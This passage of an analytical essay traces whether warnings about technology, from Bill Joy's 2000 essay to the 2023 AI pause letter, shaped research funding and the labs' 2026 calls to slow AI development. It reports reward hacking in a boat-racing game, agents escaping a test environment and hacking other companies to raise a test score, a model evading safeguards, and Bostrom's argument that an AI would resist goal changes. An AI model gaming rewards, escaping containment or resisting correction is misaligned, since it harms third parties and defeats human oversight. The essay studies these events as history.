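He expected strong resistance to the inspections but did not predict failure. He wrote that there was "a strong and solid basis for hope", because the United States had once given up biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Still, nobody relinquished anything. Federal spending on nanotechnology rose from $270 million in 2000 to a budget of $774 million in 2003, according to Roco's *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* (2003).

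The essay got a lot of attention. On the day the magazine went on sale, Markoff (2000) called Joy "an unlikely prophet", since the computer industry was usually optimistic about itself. John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid replied within a month in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had predicted a nuclear reactor in every home while pessimists predicted an apocalypse. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001), they accepted that self-replication is a serious problem but blamed "tunnel vision" for making the threats look huge and the solutions tiny. One of their examples was genetically modified food, which had looked unstoppable until consumers began to boycott it.

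If boycotts, laws and markets already restrain technology, there is less need to forbid knowledge. But people can boycott only what is already on sale, and Joy feared an accident that would leave no time for a boycott. Kurzweil shared this concern about self-replicating technologies in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos* (2001) but rejected relinquishment.

A more hostile reply, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), accused Joy of ignoring people who had already thought deeply about these dangers. Acquaintances had also told him that his worries were "old hat" and that universities were full of bioethicists. If these critics were right, a small field already existed, and Joy's essay could at most have enlarged it.

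### How much of the money did the essay explain?

The White House had already budgeted for research on nanotechnology's social effects when the magazine carrying Joy's essay went on sale. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000) went to Congress five weeks earlier, on 7 February. It proposed $28 million for "ethical, legal, and social implications and workforce" in fiscal year 2001, up from $15 million the year before. Each amount was nearly 6% of that year's nanotechnology budget, but both include worker training as well as research on social effects, with no separate figure for either.

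Three years later, Roco, who led the initiative, estimated that it was spending about $30 million a year on research with societal and educational implications. The White House had planned almost exactly that amount before the essay, and it was now only about 4% of a much larger budget. The categories may not match perfectly, and Roco counted another $50 million for research relevant to the environment. But some of that money went to using nanotechnology to clean up pollution, and much of the rest went to research on stray particles, whereas Joy had worried about machines that copy themselves.

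The government did hold a workshop on nanotechnology's effects on society in September 2000, six months after Joy's essay. There, Crow and Sarewitz argued for linking research on new technologies with research on their impacts. According to the Foresight Institute (2001), a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, the American Association for the Advancement of Science reprinted their paper in its yearbook with Joy's essay and two replies to it. So people in the field treated the essay as part of their debate, but the government had already promised in its February plan to study the same questions.

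The attention did not quickly lead to grants. In fiscal year 2001 the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals on societal implications as part of its nanotechnology programme. It received few and funded none, according to a National Academy of Sciences review quoted in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). Roco lists two awards from 2001 that may have come through other programmes, including one for a study of ethics among nanotechnology researchers. The Academy blamed the way NSF had set up the competition, in which social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers for the same money and the committees that judged the proposals included no social scientists.

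Joy's name does appear in the record of the 2003 law. In its briefing for a hearing that April, the House committee mentioned his essay and *Prey*, a 2002 thriller by Michael Crichton about murderous swarms of tiny robots. The committee noted that many experts had dismissed Joy's predictions as science fiction, but that the article "did energize a debate". Kurzweil, whose predictions had alarmed Joy, was one of the four witnesses.

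Three weeks later, Representatives Brad Sherman and Chris Bell proposed reserving at least 5% of the money for research on societal and ethical implications. *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reports that fears of "grey goo", runaway self-copying machines, motivated the proposal, and that the two men took the 5% figure from the Human Genome Project. The bill at that point authorised about $2.4 billion over three years, so their amendment would have guaranteed nearly $120 million, but the committee rejected it. The committee's report on the bill, the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (House Committee on Science, 2003), justified the research by citing the ethics programme that the Genome Project had run since 1990 and public debates about biotechnology, without mentioning Joy.

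In December 2003 President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), which required a research programme on ethical, legal and environmental concerns and required nanotechnology centres to work on those concerns too. The Act did not set aside a specific sum for this work, so it contains no dedicated funding that the essay could have prompted.

The essay is more likely to have influenced some of the Act's wording. The Act required officials to consider "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" and required a study of whether self-replicating machines needed safety standards. Both provisions are odd in a law about materials research, and they are close to what Joy feared. Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, note that the concern about artificial intelligence may have been a sincere precaution or an empty concession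 to calm the public. Sherman had put similar wording into the House bill, and he could have got the idea from Joy, Crichton or Kurzweil.

The essay may also have helped make officials fear the public's reaction. Fisher and Mahajan write that the government remembered the opposition to nuclear power and modified crops and wanted to avoid a repeat. An official at the Commerce Department said that "as a business proposition" it had to identify legitimate ethical issues early. Maynard (2008) also connects the Act's societal provisions with the lessons of earlier controversies. Joy contributed to the alarm, but so did Crichton, Greenpeace and the ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that published its own critical report in 2003. If the essay had never appeared, Congress would probably have passed much the same law, perhaps without the clause on superhuman AI.

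A research field did grow up around nanotechnology's effects. In 2005 NSF funded two university centres to study nanotechnology in society, at Arizona State and UC Santa Barbara, and toxicologists tested nanoparticles on cells and animals. But nobody could experiment on the self-replicating robots Joy had warned about, because none existed.

### Wiener and Good

Warnings about intelligent machines also predate Joy's. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", published in *Science*, that machines that learn can outdo their programmers and may act too fast for anyone to intervene. People would therefore need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire", which is a fair summary of what researchers now call the alignment problem.

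Arthur Samuel, who had written the draughts-playing program that Wiener used as an example, published a refutation in the same journal that September. Samuel argued that a machine could only carry out its programmers' intentions. No experiment could settle the dispute, and the two articles did not lead to a research programme.

The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". He said the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Researchers often quote this as an early warning, though Good's article opens by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine soon. Neither he nor Wiener called for a halt, so an unreasonable demand can't explain why no research field formed for decades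 afterwards.

A warning can fail to start a research field even when it gives researchers a specific problem to work on. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, published "The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)". They proposed technical ways to stop a software agent from causing harm while it pursued a goal, such as by deleting files to free disk space. Few other researchers took up the problem. The agents of 1994 could do very little, and no foundation was paying for research on making them safe.

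MIRI began as the Singularity Institute in 2000, the year Joy's essay appeared. Yudkowsky and two donors founded it to speed up the creation of superhuman AI, and he concluded only later that such AI would be dangerous by default. MIRI continued to work on this danger for more than a decade with private donations, but most computer scientists ignored the subject.

### The 2015 letter

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject to a much larger audience in 2014 with *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine much smarter than people might pursue almost any goal, that it would resist attempts to change that goal, and that its makers might get only one chance to choose the goal well. He wanted researchers to solve the problem of control before anyone built such a machine, but he did not demand a halt. Elon Musk recommended the book that August and wrote that AI was potentially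 more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, gathered AI researchers and people worried about AI in Puerto Rico. It then published an open letter that thousands of people signed, including many leading researchers. The letter described AI's potential benefits as huge and recommended more research to make AI "robust and beneficial", so it reads almost like the opposite of the institute's 2023 letter. An attached paper listed topics that a computer scientist could start on, such as proving that a program meets its specification, checking that the specification is what people want, and keeping the ability to correct a system after it goes wrong.

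Days later Musk gave the institute $10 million. In July it awarded about $7 million, from Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy, to 37 research teams. Stuart Russell, Bostrom and MIRI were among the recipients. Nearly 300 teams had applied within months, so there was clearly more interest in the subject than money to fund it.

This looks like strong evidence that research agendas start fields and calls to stop don't. It is weaker than that, because the two were never tried under the same conditions. By 2015, neural networks had begun to beat older methods at recognising images, and Google had bought the AI company DeepMind. The letter might have failed in 1965, and a letter calling for a halt in 2015 might also have attracted donors. Musk's alarm also came before his gift, so a frightening book probably helped to pay for the calm letter. Warnings of this kind may work on funders and agendas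 on researchers. (The same warnings also drew in some of the people who went on to found AI companies.)

Some calls for restraint produced research. Biologists who observed the recombinant DNA moratorium had to learn how well altered bacteria could survive outside a laboratory before they could relax their rules. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto called on scientists to meet, which led to the Pugwash conferences. Both gave scientists something to do. Joy mostly told researchers what not to study, and someone who agreed with him could respond by changing careers, which would not start a research field. The 2023 pause letter combined the two approaches, because it called for labs to stop some work for six months and use the time to develop shared safety rules.

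Working systems soon gave AI safety researchers much more to do. In June 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which set out five practical problems. One was *reward hacking*, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Later that year OpenAI described an example of Wiener's problem that a student could reproduce on a computer. It had trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and the program learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while its boat crashed and caught fire. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

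Once researchers could reproduce failures, they could test remedies. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked more like a backflip. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT, so the safety research also made AI more useful and easier to sell.

Wiener's article has since become a standard citation. Russell quotes the passage about purpose in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. But Russell and his colleagues could have found the problem without Wiener, because by then they were seeing it in their own programs.

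### Has the field grown since the pause letter?

Stephen McAleese estimated in a September 2022 post on the forum LessWrong that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 100 on related work such as policy. In September 2025 he put the figures at about 600 and 500. These numbers are rough because they depend on which organisations he knew about and on guesses about how many people at the large companies count as safety researchers.

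Total funding is harder to calculate because AI companies don't publish what they spend on safety, but some single programmes are now larger than the 2015 grants. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. In July 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

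McAleese's counts show no clear change in trend around March 2023, but they could easily miss one. Going from 300 to 600 technical researchers in three years requires growth of about 26% a year. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that the number of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, which is about 32% a year. Paper counts are an imperfect measure of the number of researchers, and the Observatory used a broad definition of safety. But the field was evidently growing fast well before the letter, and the later growth in these figures can be explained without it.

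Policy and other non-technical work grew faster, from 100 people to 500. A public call for government action would plausibly have its largest effect there. But some of the increase probably comes from better counting, and governments also began to hire people and write laws in those years.

Some of the new money was arranged before the pause letter. In late February 2023, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, announced that NSF would offer $20 million for research on safe AI systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. He wrote that the negotiations had taken a year, so they had also begun before ChatGPT's release. NSF announced the first awards that October. Someone who looked only at that date might credit the pause letter with the awards, just as they might credit Joy with money that the White House had already requested.

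The British case gives more support to the value of unheeded warnings. In mid-March 2023 the government announced a taskforce to build up the country's own abilities in large AI models, and in April it promised £100 million. That month the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". In June the government chose him to run the taskforce. Under Hogarth it concentrated on safety, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. The race did not slow, but Hogarth got to direct a large research budget. His essay may have helped him get the job, though he had also invested in many AI companies and written about the industry for years.

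### Could ChatGPT explain the growth?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, four months before the pause letter made the news. Within weeks, millions of people had used a system that could write essays but sometimes made up facts. Students had a reason to think AI might matter in their lifetimes, and researchers without a large laboratory could study a powerful model through a web page. Both would have made the field grow even without the letter. Yoshua Bengio, perhaps the most eminent researcher to turn to safety in 2023, has said that ChatGPT made him rethink how soon dangerous AI might arrive. That change of mind led him to sign the letter.

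ChatGPT explains most of the growth better than the letter does, but the two may have worked together. A student impressed by ChatGPT could have gone to work on making chatbots faster rather than on safety. Such students could learn from the letter that there was a safety problem and that Bengio and Russell took it seriously, but they could also have learned that from Bostrom's book or the news coverage of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google that May.

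Application dates from training programmes for safety researchers could help separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the letter. If applications rose steadily from December 2022, ChatGPT is the likelier cause, and a jump in April 2023 would suggest a later cause. But OpenAI released GPT-4 only about two weeks before the letter made the news, so monthly figures could not separate the effects of those two events. The date of a researcher's first safety paper would be even less useful, because a paper can take a year to write.

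Safety's share of research on language models would be more informative than the number of safety papers. That share should have risen if warnings directed people towards safety in particular, but stayed about the same if ChatGPT just attracted people to language models. The comparison would have to leave out papers that added the word "safety" only because it had become fashionable.

Funders could answer part of the question from their own records. A foundation's minutes would show whether a programme was under discussion in February 2023 and whether anybody mentioned the letter when the board approved it. Researchers could also compare university departments where a professor signed the letter with similar departments where nobody did, since students in both had access to ChatGPT. Professors who signed were probably more interested in safety to begin with, so researchers would need to start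 the comparison several years before 2023 and look for a gap that widened only afterwards.

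## Did the 2023 pause letter help bring about the 2026 calls for a slowdown?

The leading labs refused to pause after the 2023 letter, but in 2026 they began asking for help in slowing down. More than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement in July, and in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX publicly endorsed a slower pace. If the letter helped bring about this change, that would be its most important indirect effect.

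### From refusal to "pacing"

No lab paused in 2023. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers that month, but thought "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often been exaggerated.

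According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic revealed on 7 April that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for almost two decades. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, and disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

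A week later, on 28 July, the employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody yet had the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop what the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

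Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Most employees did not sign. By one count that thezvi quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

The pressure grew in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Two days later, on 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.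 *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he might seek a joint voluntary pause with rival labs.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

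According to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed early that afternoon, and Hassabis wrote that evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Governments and the United Nations took up the subject later that month. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and that Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The Next Web reported that in November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no common limits on risk.

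On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legislation including speed limits on AI systems that build their own successors. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

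### What has slowed so far

The companies have halted or delayed some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the summer halts. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) and *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (Yicai, 2026), a Chinese business news report, cover the later ones.

| Company | When | What it halted or delayed | Reason |
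|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summer 2026 | Some training, for two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Announced about 1 September | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two security incidents |
| OpenAI | September | Training and evaluation of its most powerful models | A model had got round safeguards and reached the internet |
| Anthropic | November to January at the earliest | Pre-training of its next model, by at least six weeks | Safety and security work, with no incident behind it |

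Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text, so delaying it delays every later stage. Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to make later models more capable.

These measures fall far short of the joint, verifiable six-month halt that the pause letter requested. In 2026 each company chose its own dates and which training to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Outside evaluators have since started work at Anthropic and may help with verification, but they cannot make rival companies stop training.

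The halts didn't visibly slow progress either. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, in the first days of September. The following week it announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. A two-week halt may delay a release slightly, but a company's researchers can do other work in the meantime.

### How to test rival explanations

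Nobody can rerun the past three years without the pause letter. When historians and political scientists face this problem, they often use *process tracing*. They list rival explanations for one event, work out what documents and events each explanation would lead them to expect, and then look for them. Evidence supports an explanation only if it is more likely to exist when the explanation is true than when it is false. For an explanation H and a piece of evidence E,

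odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false).

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two kinds of test for an explanation. In a *hoop test*, the evidence is almost certain to exist if the explanation is true, so its absence nearly rules the explanation out. In a *smoking-gun test*, the evidence is very unlikely to exist unless the explanation is true, so finding it nearly confirms the explanation, but failing to find it does little to weaken the explanation.

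Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the pause letter contributed to the July statement. An organiser might have written an email saying that lab employees needed a version of the 2023 letter they could sign. Perhaps the chance that such an email exists is 10% if the letter contributed and 0.5% if it didn't. Finding it would multiply the odds by 20 and raise the probability to about 95%. Searching all the organisers' emails and finding nothing would lower it only to about 47%. Nobody appears to have published those emails, so the evidence has to come from public statements and dates.

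The 2026 calls for a slowdown have at least four plausible explanations, and more than one can be true: faster progress in AI, the security incidents, the companies' own interests, and earlier warnings such as the pause letter.

### Faster progress

The people calling for a slowdown gave faster progress as their reason, and those closest to it spoke first, as we would expect if that progress led to the calls. The July signatories based their request on the prospect of automated AI research. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly building its own successors.

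akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the signatory list from the day of publication, preserves all 70 comments that signatories had left in public. About half of them mention the speed of AI or the pressure of competition. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote that the models themselves did more of the work every month. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, had written his own code a year earlier and now only gave Claude instructions.

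Anthropic was the first lab to call for a way to pause, and a larger share of its staff signed than at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. That fits this explanation, since Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. But Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about safety, which would produce the same pattern.

Fast progress does not by itself persuade people to slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw the same progress and said in September, "We can't pause", because China would not. To want a slowdown, people must also believe that speed is dangerous and that rivals could agree to go slower. Lab employees might have got those beliefs from the pause letter, from two decades of earlier writing about AI, or from watching their own models. So evidence that progress influenced them is not evidence against the influence of warnings.

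### The incidents

The security incidents were probably not the main cause, because the calls started before OpenAI disclosed the break-ins. Hassabis spoke in January, and Anthropic made its proposal on 4 June, about seven weeks before the disclosure. The July statement does not mention any break-in, and when Anthropic endorsed it, the company cited its own June research on AI that improves itself.

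The incidents explain the halts well, since OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training after their own models misbehaved. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment.

Some insiders instead credited "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan quotes a well-known OpenAI employee who posts as Roon: "Pacing the frontier success story?" The timing is evidence against this explanation for OpenAI's first halt. thezvi, writing the day after the statement came out, mentions that Altman had already said on a podcast that OpenAI had at least partly halted. The employees could have pressed Altman before they published the statement, since he told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company,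 so it didn't need a petition to know that something was wrong.

The incidents probably also made the September calls more urgent. Amodei said the Hugging Face break-in was his other reason for changing his mind. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but just as badly behaved could take over the entire internet. The UN's scientific panel on AI cited the same break-in when it warned that safeguards were "unravelling".

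### Company interest

Amodei's company, Anthropic, had a lot to gain from rules that preserved the current ranking of AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the calls were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain.

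If the companies were acting out of self-interest, they would probably ask for rules in general while resisting particular ones. There is some evidence of this. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of working to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Self-interested companies would probably also make their calls when they feared something worse, and these companies did. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI, and the midterm elections were seven weeks away. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

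OpenAI also had less to lose by slowing down than it seemed, at least for a while. Siddiqui reports that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company in that position gives up less by training fewer models.

But some of the evidence suggests that the companies were not acting only out of self-interest. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic delayed its next model even though no incident had forced it to. Freezing the race would not obviously help OpenAI or Musk's company, which were behind. Of the first 1,134 people to sign the July statement, 267 did so anonymously, which does little for a company's image and suggests that some employees worried about what their employers or colleagues would think.

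Self-interest alone also cannot explain the timing. Leading companies would have liked rules that kept out competitors in 2023 too, yet none of them endorsed a halt then. The politics and the danger had probably changed by 2026, and company interest then influenced what the leaders asked for.

### Earlier warnings

If the pause letter contributed to the 2026 calls, some of the people behind them probably knew of it, drew on it or worked with its authors. A few such links exist.

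Amodei's September essay links to the letter when it mentions that people had proposed pausing or slowing AI "as far back as 2023", but only to say that pausing "made little sense back then". The letter may still have influenced him by making him think about what would have to change before he accepted a pause. Or he may have searched for an old example of a view he wanted to distinguish from his own.

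At least two people, Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, signed both the pause letter in 2023 and "Pacing the Frontier" in 2026. Both were among the DeepMind researchers who signed the pause letter, and Krakovna co-founded the Future of Life Institute. This is the same kind of link as the one between the Franck Report and the later campaigns for arms control, and it has the same weakness. Two researchers who had worried about AI for years would probably have signed in 2026 even without the 2023 letter.

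The July statement seems to reflect lessons from the earlier failure. thezvi praises it for using the word "pacing" instead of "pause", "slowdown" or "shutdown", and for asking only for preparations. An OpenAI employee called it the first letter of its kind that he found "meaningfully reasonable". The pause letter may have made the new statement look moderate by comparison, as a radical flank is supposed to do. Or it may simply have failed to persuade him, and he would have welcomed the milder request in 2023.

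None of the signatories mentioned the pause letter, the most famous call for a pause in their field, in their 70 public comments. They also didn't say what influenced them, so the comments don't settle whether the letter helped. Some did refer to earlier calls or to history. Stephanie Chan of Google mentioned that leaders including Hassabis had supported the ability to slow down, Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic linked to his own March 2026 essay, and an engineer at Meta took the treaty that saved the ozone layer as a model.

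This counts only slightly against the letter. People who sign a petition rarely list the earlier ones that helped bring it about, and those who wanted to sound moderate had a reason not to mention the 2023 letter. The comments are also a weak test of influence, since only one of the 70 names the Hugging Face break-in, even though it had been in the news for only a week and journalists treated it as the reason for the statement.

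Two commenters hoped the statement would create common knowledge. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said this was why he signed. Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at all the labs, in China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. Tegmark had similar hopes for the pause letter. But if the letter had already created common knowledge inside the labs, Schulman and Klingner would not have needed to create it in 2026.

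The Future of Life Institute had more reason than anyone to claim credit. In 2023 it had counted UNESCO's appeal among the results of its pause letter within days. But when its president, Anthony Aguirre, responded to the UN speeches in September 2026, he did not mention the letter. He welcomed the calls for pacing but said they were not enough. He wanted governments to license AI systems, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm, and stop work on the most dangerous capabilities, including AI that improves itself.

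The evidence of influence is better for more recent warnings from insiders. Siddiqui reports that Altman's talk of a joint pause followed resignations and viral warnings from former researchers. Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon resigned, but about a week before the resignation, Anthropic had promised to say more "in the coming weeks" about how it would contribute to pacing. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or tone, but Anthropic had already decided to say something.

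### Did people forget that they had changed their minds?

Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of PauseAI, thinks people underestimate how far the debate has moved. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she argues that people judge themselves against the opinions around them. Someone who remembers always being "more progressive" than average applies that memory to today's standards and forgets once holding the old view. She gives the example of Americans who opposed gay marriage in 2000 and now sincerely believe they never minded it.

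Elmore, who wrote the essay before the July statement, thought the same thing was already happening with AI. When she started organising, safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was almost impossible, that voters didn't care enough, and that extinction was too strange a subject for a mass movement. About three years later, she wrote, Americans ranked the danger of AI above abortion and guns, and Mitt Romney, once the Republican candidate for president, called the extinction risk "our highest and most urgent national priority". The White House had just used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable, and she described this as a partial pause.

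One of the best examples of her point appeared three months later. On the day Musk endorsed Amodei's essay, Berkowitz reported that Musk had pointedly not joined earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Musk was the most famous signatory of the pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt in 2023. Berkowitz may have meant only the calls of that summer, but most readers would not have guessed that Musk had signed the letter.

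Some of Elmore's other examples are weaker. Her claim about voters is hard to reconcile with the poll in which only 6% put AI among their top two issues, though it may rest on a different question. The export controls stopped people from using a finished model but did not stop Anthropic from training the next one, and Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the company restored access after several weeks. Elmore also mentioned that Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had commented "Yes" when sharing an article that argued developers should stop at once if their own dire warnings were true. By September he was promoting the argument that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up, so he probably meant to mock the warnings, not to endorse a halt.

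Elmore's theory also makes the letter's influence harder to test. If people forget that they changed their minds, they won't remember what changed them. She would therefore predict the silence of the 70 commenters, but so would someone who thinks the letter did nothing. Interviews in 2026 can't distinguish between these explanations, but diaries, chat logs and surveys from 2023 might.

The obvious reply to Elmore is that the idea that became popular was being able to slow down later, not a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the July signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Nate Soares, who had signed the pause letter, called the July statement decent "by the standards of 2024" and complained that it played down the danger.

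This weaker position was not new in 2026, either. The pause letter had quoted OpenAI's view that the most advanced labs might at some point need to limit the growth of their computing power. When OpenAI endorsed the July statement more than three years later, it again wrote that "at some point in the future" the world might need to pace AI. OpenAI held that view before the pause letter, so the letter can't have given it the idea. If OpenAI's leaders always meant to slow down once AI became dangerous enough, the calls of 2026 would have come without the letter.

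Elmore could fairly answer that it is easy to support a slowdown at some unspecified time. In 2023 OpenAI had one sentence about a slowdown in a blog post. By 2026 it was campaigning publicly with its rivals and had stopped training some of its models. This is a large change in what companies were willing to do, but it does not show what caused the change. The companies' leaders mostly cited what AI had begun to do since the letter.

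Elmore's career is the clearest link to the letter. She wrote that she had asked the Berkeley experts about a pause because the idea had polled so well after the letter came out. The letter therefore helped to start an organisation that has campaigned for a pause ever since. But we lack evidence that her campaign, or any other that grew out of the letter, affected what Amodei or Altman did.

### Would a pause in 2023 have come too early?

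Amodei thinks the pause letter was wrong at the time, even though he now wants to slow down. He asks what researchers would have done with six extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so testing them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He argues that today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and that an extra year or two would be very valuable.

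Others in AI safety have reached a similar conclusion. Some believe that a global pause in 2023 would have prevented a lot of useful research while hardly reducing the risk of catastrophe, and that it would have been better to pause only once models reached specified danger levels. One commentator quoted by thezvi used to think slowing down was pointless, and that a year's pause at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents were speeding up the best safety researchers, and now thinks six extra months "might decide how this goes".

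This is a good argument about technical research. If safety researchers get much more done with a 2026 model than with a 2023 model, a month of delay now is worth more than a month then. But the pause letter asked for time mainly so that labs could write shared safety rules, rather than for experiments. Three years later, the July signatories complained that the world still had no technical or governance tools for slowing down together. Dawn Song of Meta, who signed the statement, wrote that such tools "cannot be safely invented in the middle of a crisis". If she is right, 2023 was a good time to start on them, because there was no crisis.

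Some people who favour a halt agree that a short pause in 2023 would have achieved little by itself, but think it would have made later pauses easier, because companies and governments would have done it once already. It could also have made later pauses harder. If the labs had stopped for six months and nothing dangerous had turned up, executives could have cited the wasted time whenever anyone proposed another pause.

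Amodei is not a neutral judge of this. Anthropic had released its first Claude model two weeks before the pause letter came out, and a halt would have badly hurt the company. Even if his argument is right, it does not show that the letter had no influence, because a premature demand can still help spread an idea.

### The limits of a single case

The pause letter is only one case, and people study it, like Szilard's petition, partly because of what happened afterwards. So even proof that the letter helped would not show how often ignored letters help.

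This one case does show that a failed public demand for a pause need not make it impossible for the companies to support slowing down. Two of the leading companies endorsed a weaker version of the demand a little over three years after the letter. They carefully avoided the word "pause", however, so the letter may have made that word harder for them to use.

A comparison with China doesn't settle whether the pause letter had an effect. Berkowitz writes that nobody there was having the same second thoughts in September, and Chinese developers may have heard less of the Western debate about pausing. But they also had less advanced models, a different government and no break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and any of these could explain the difference.

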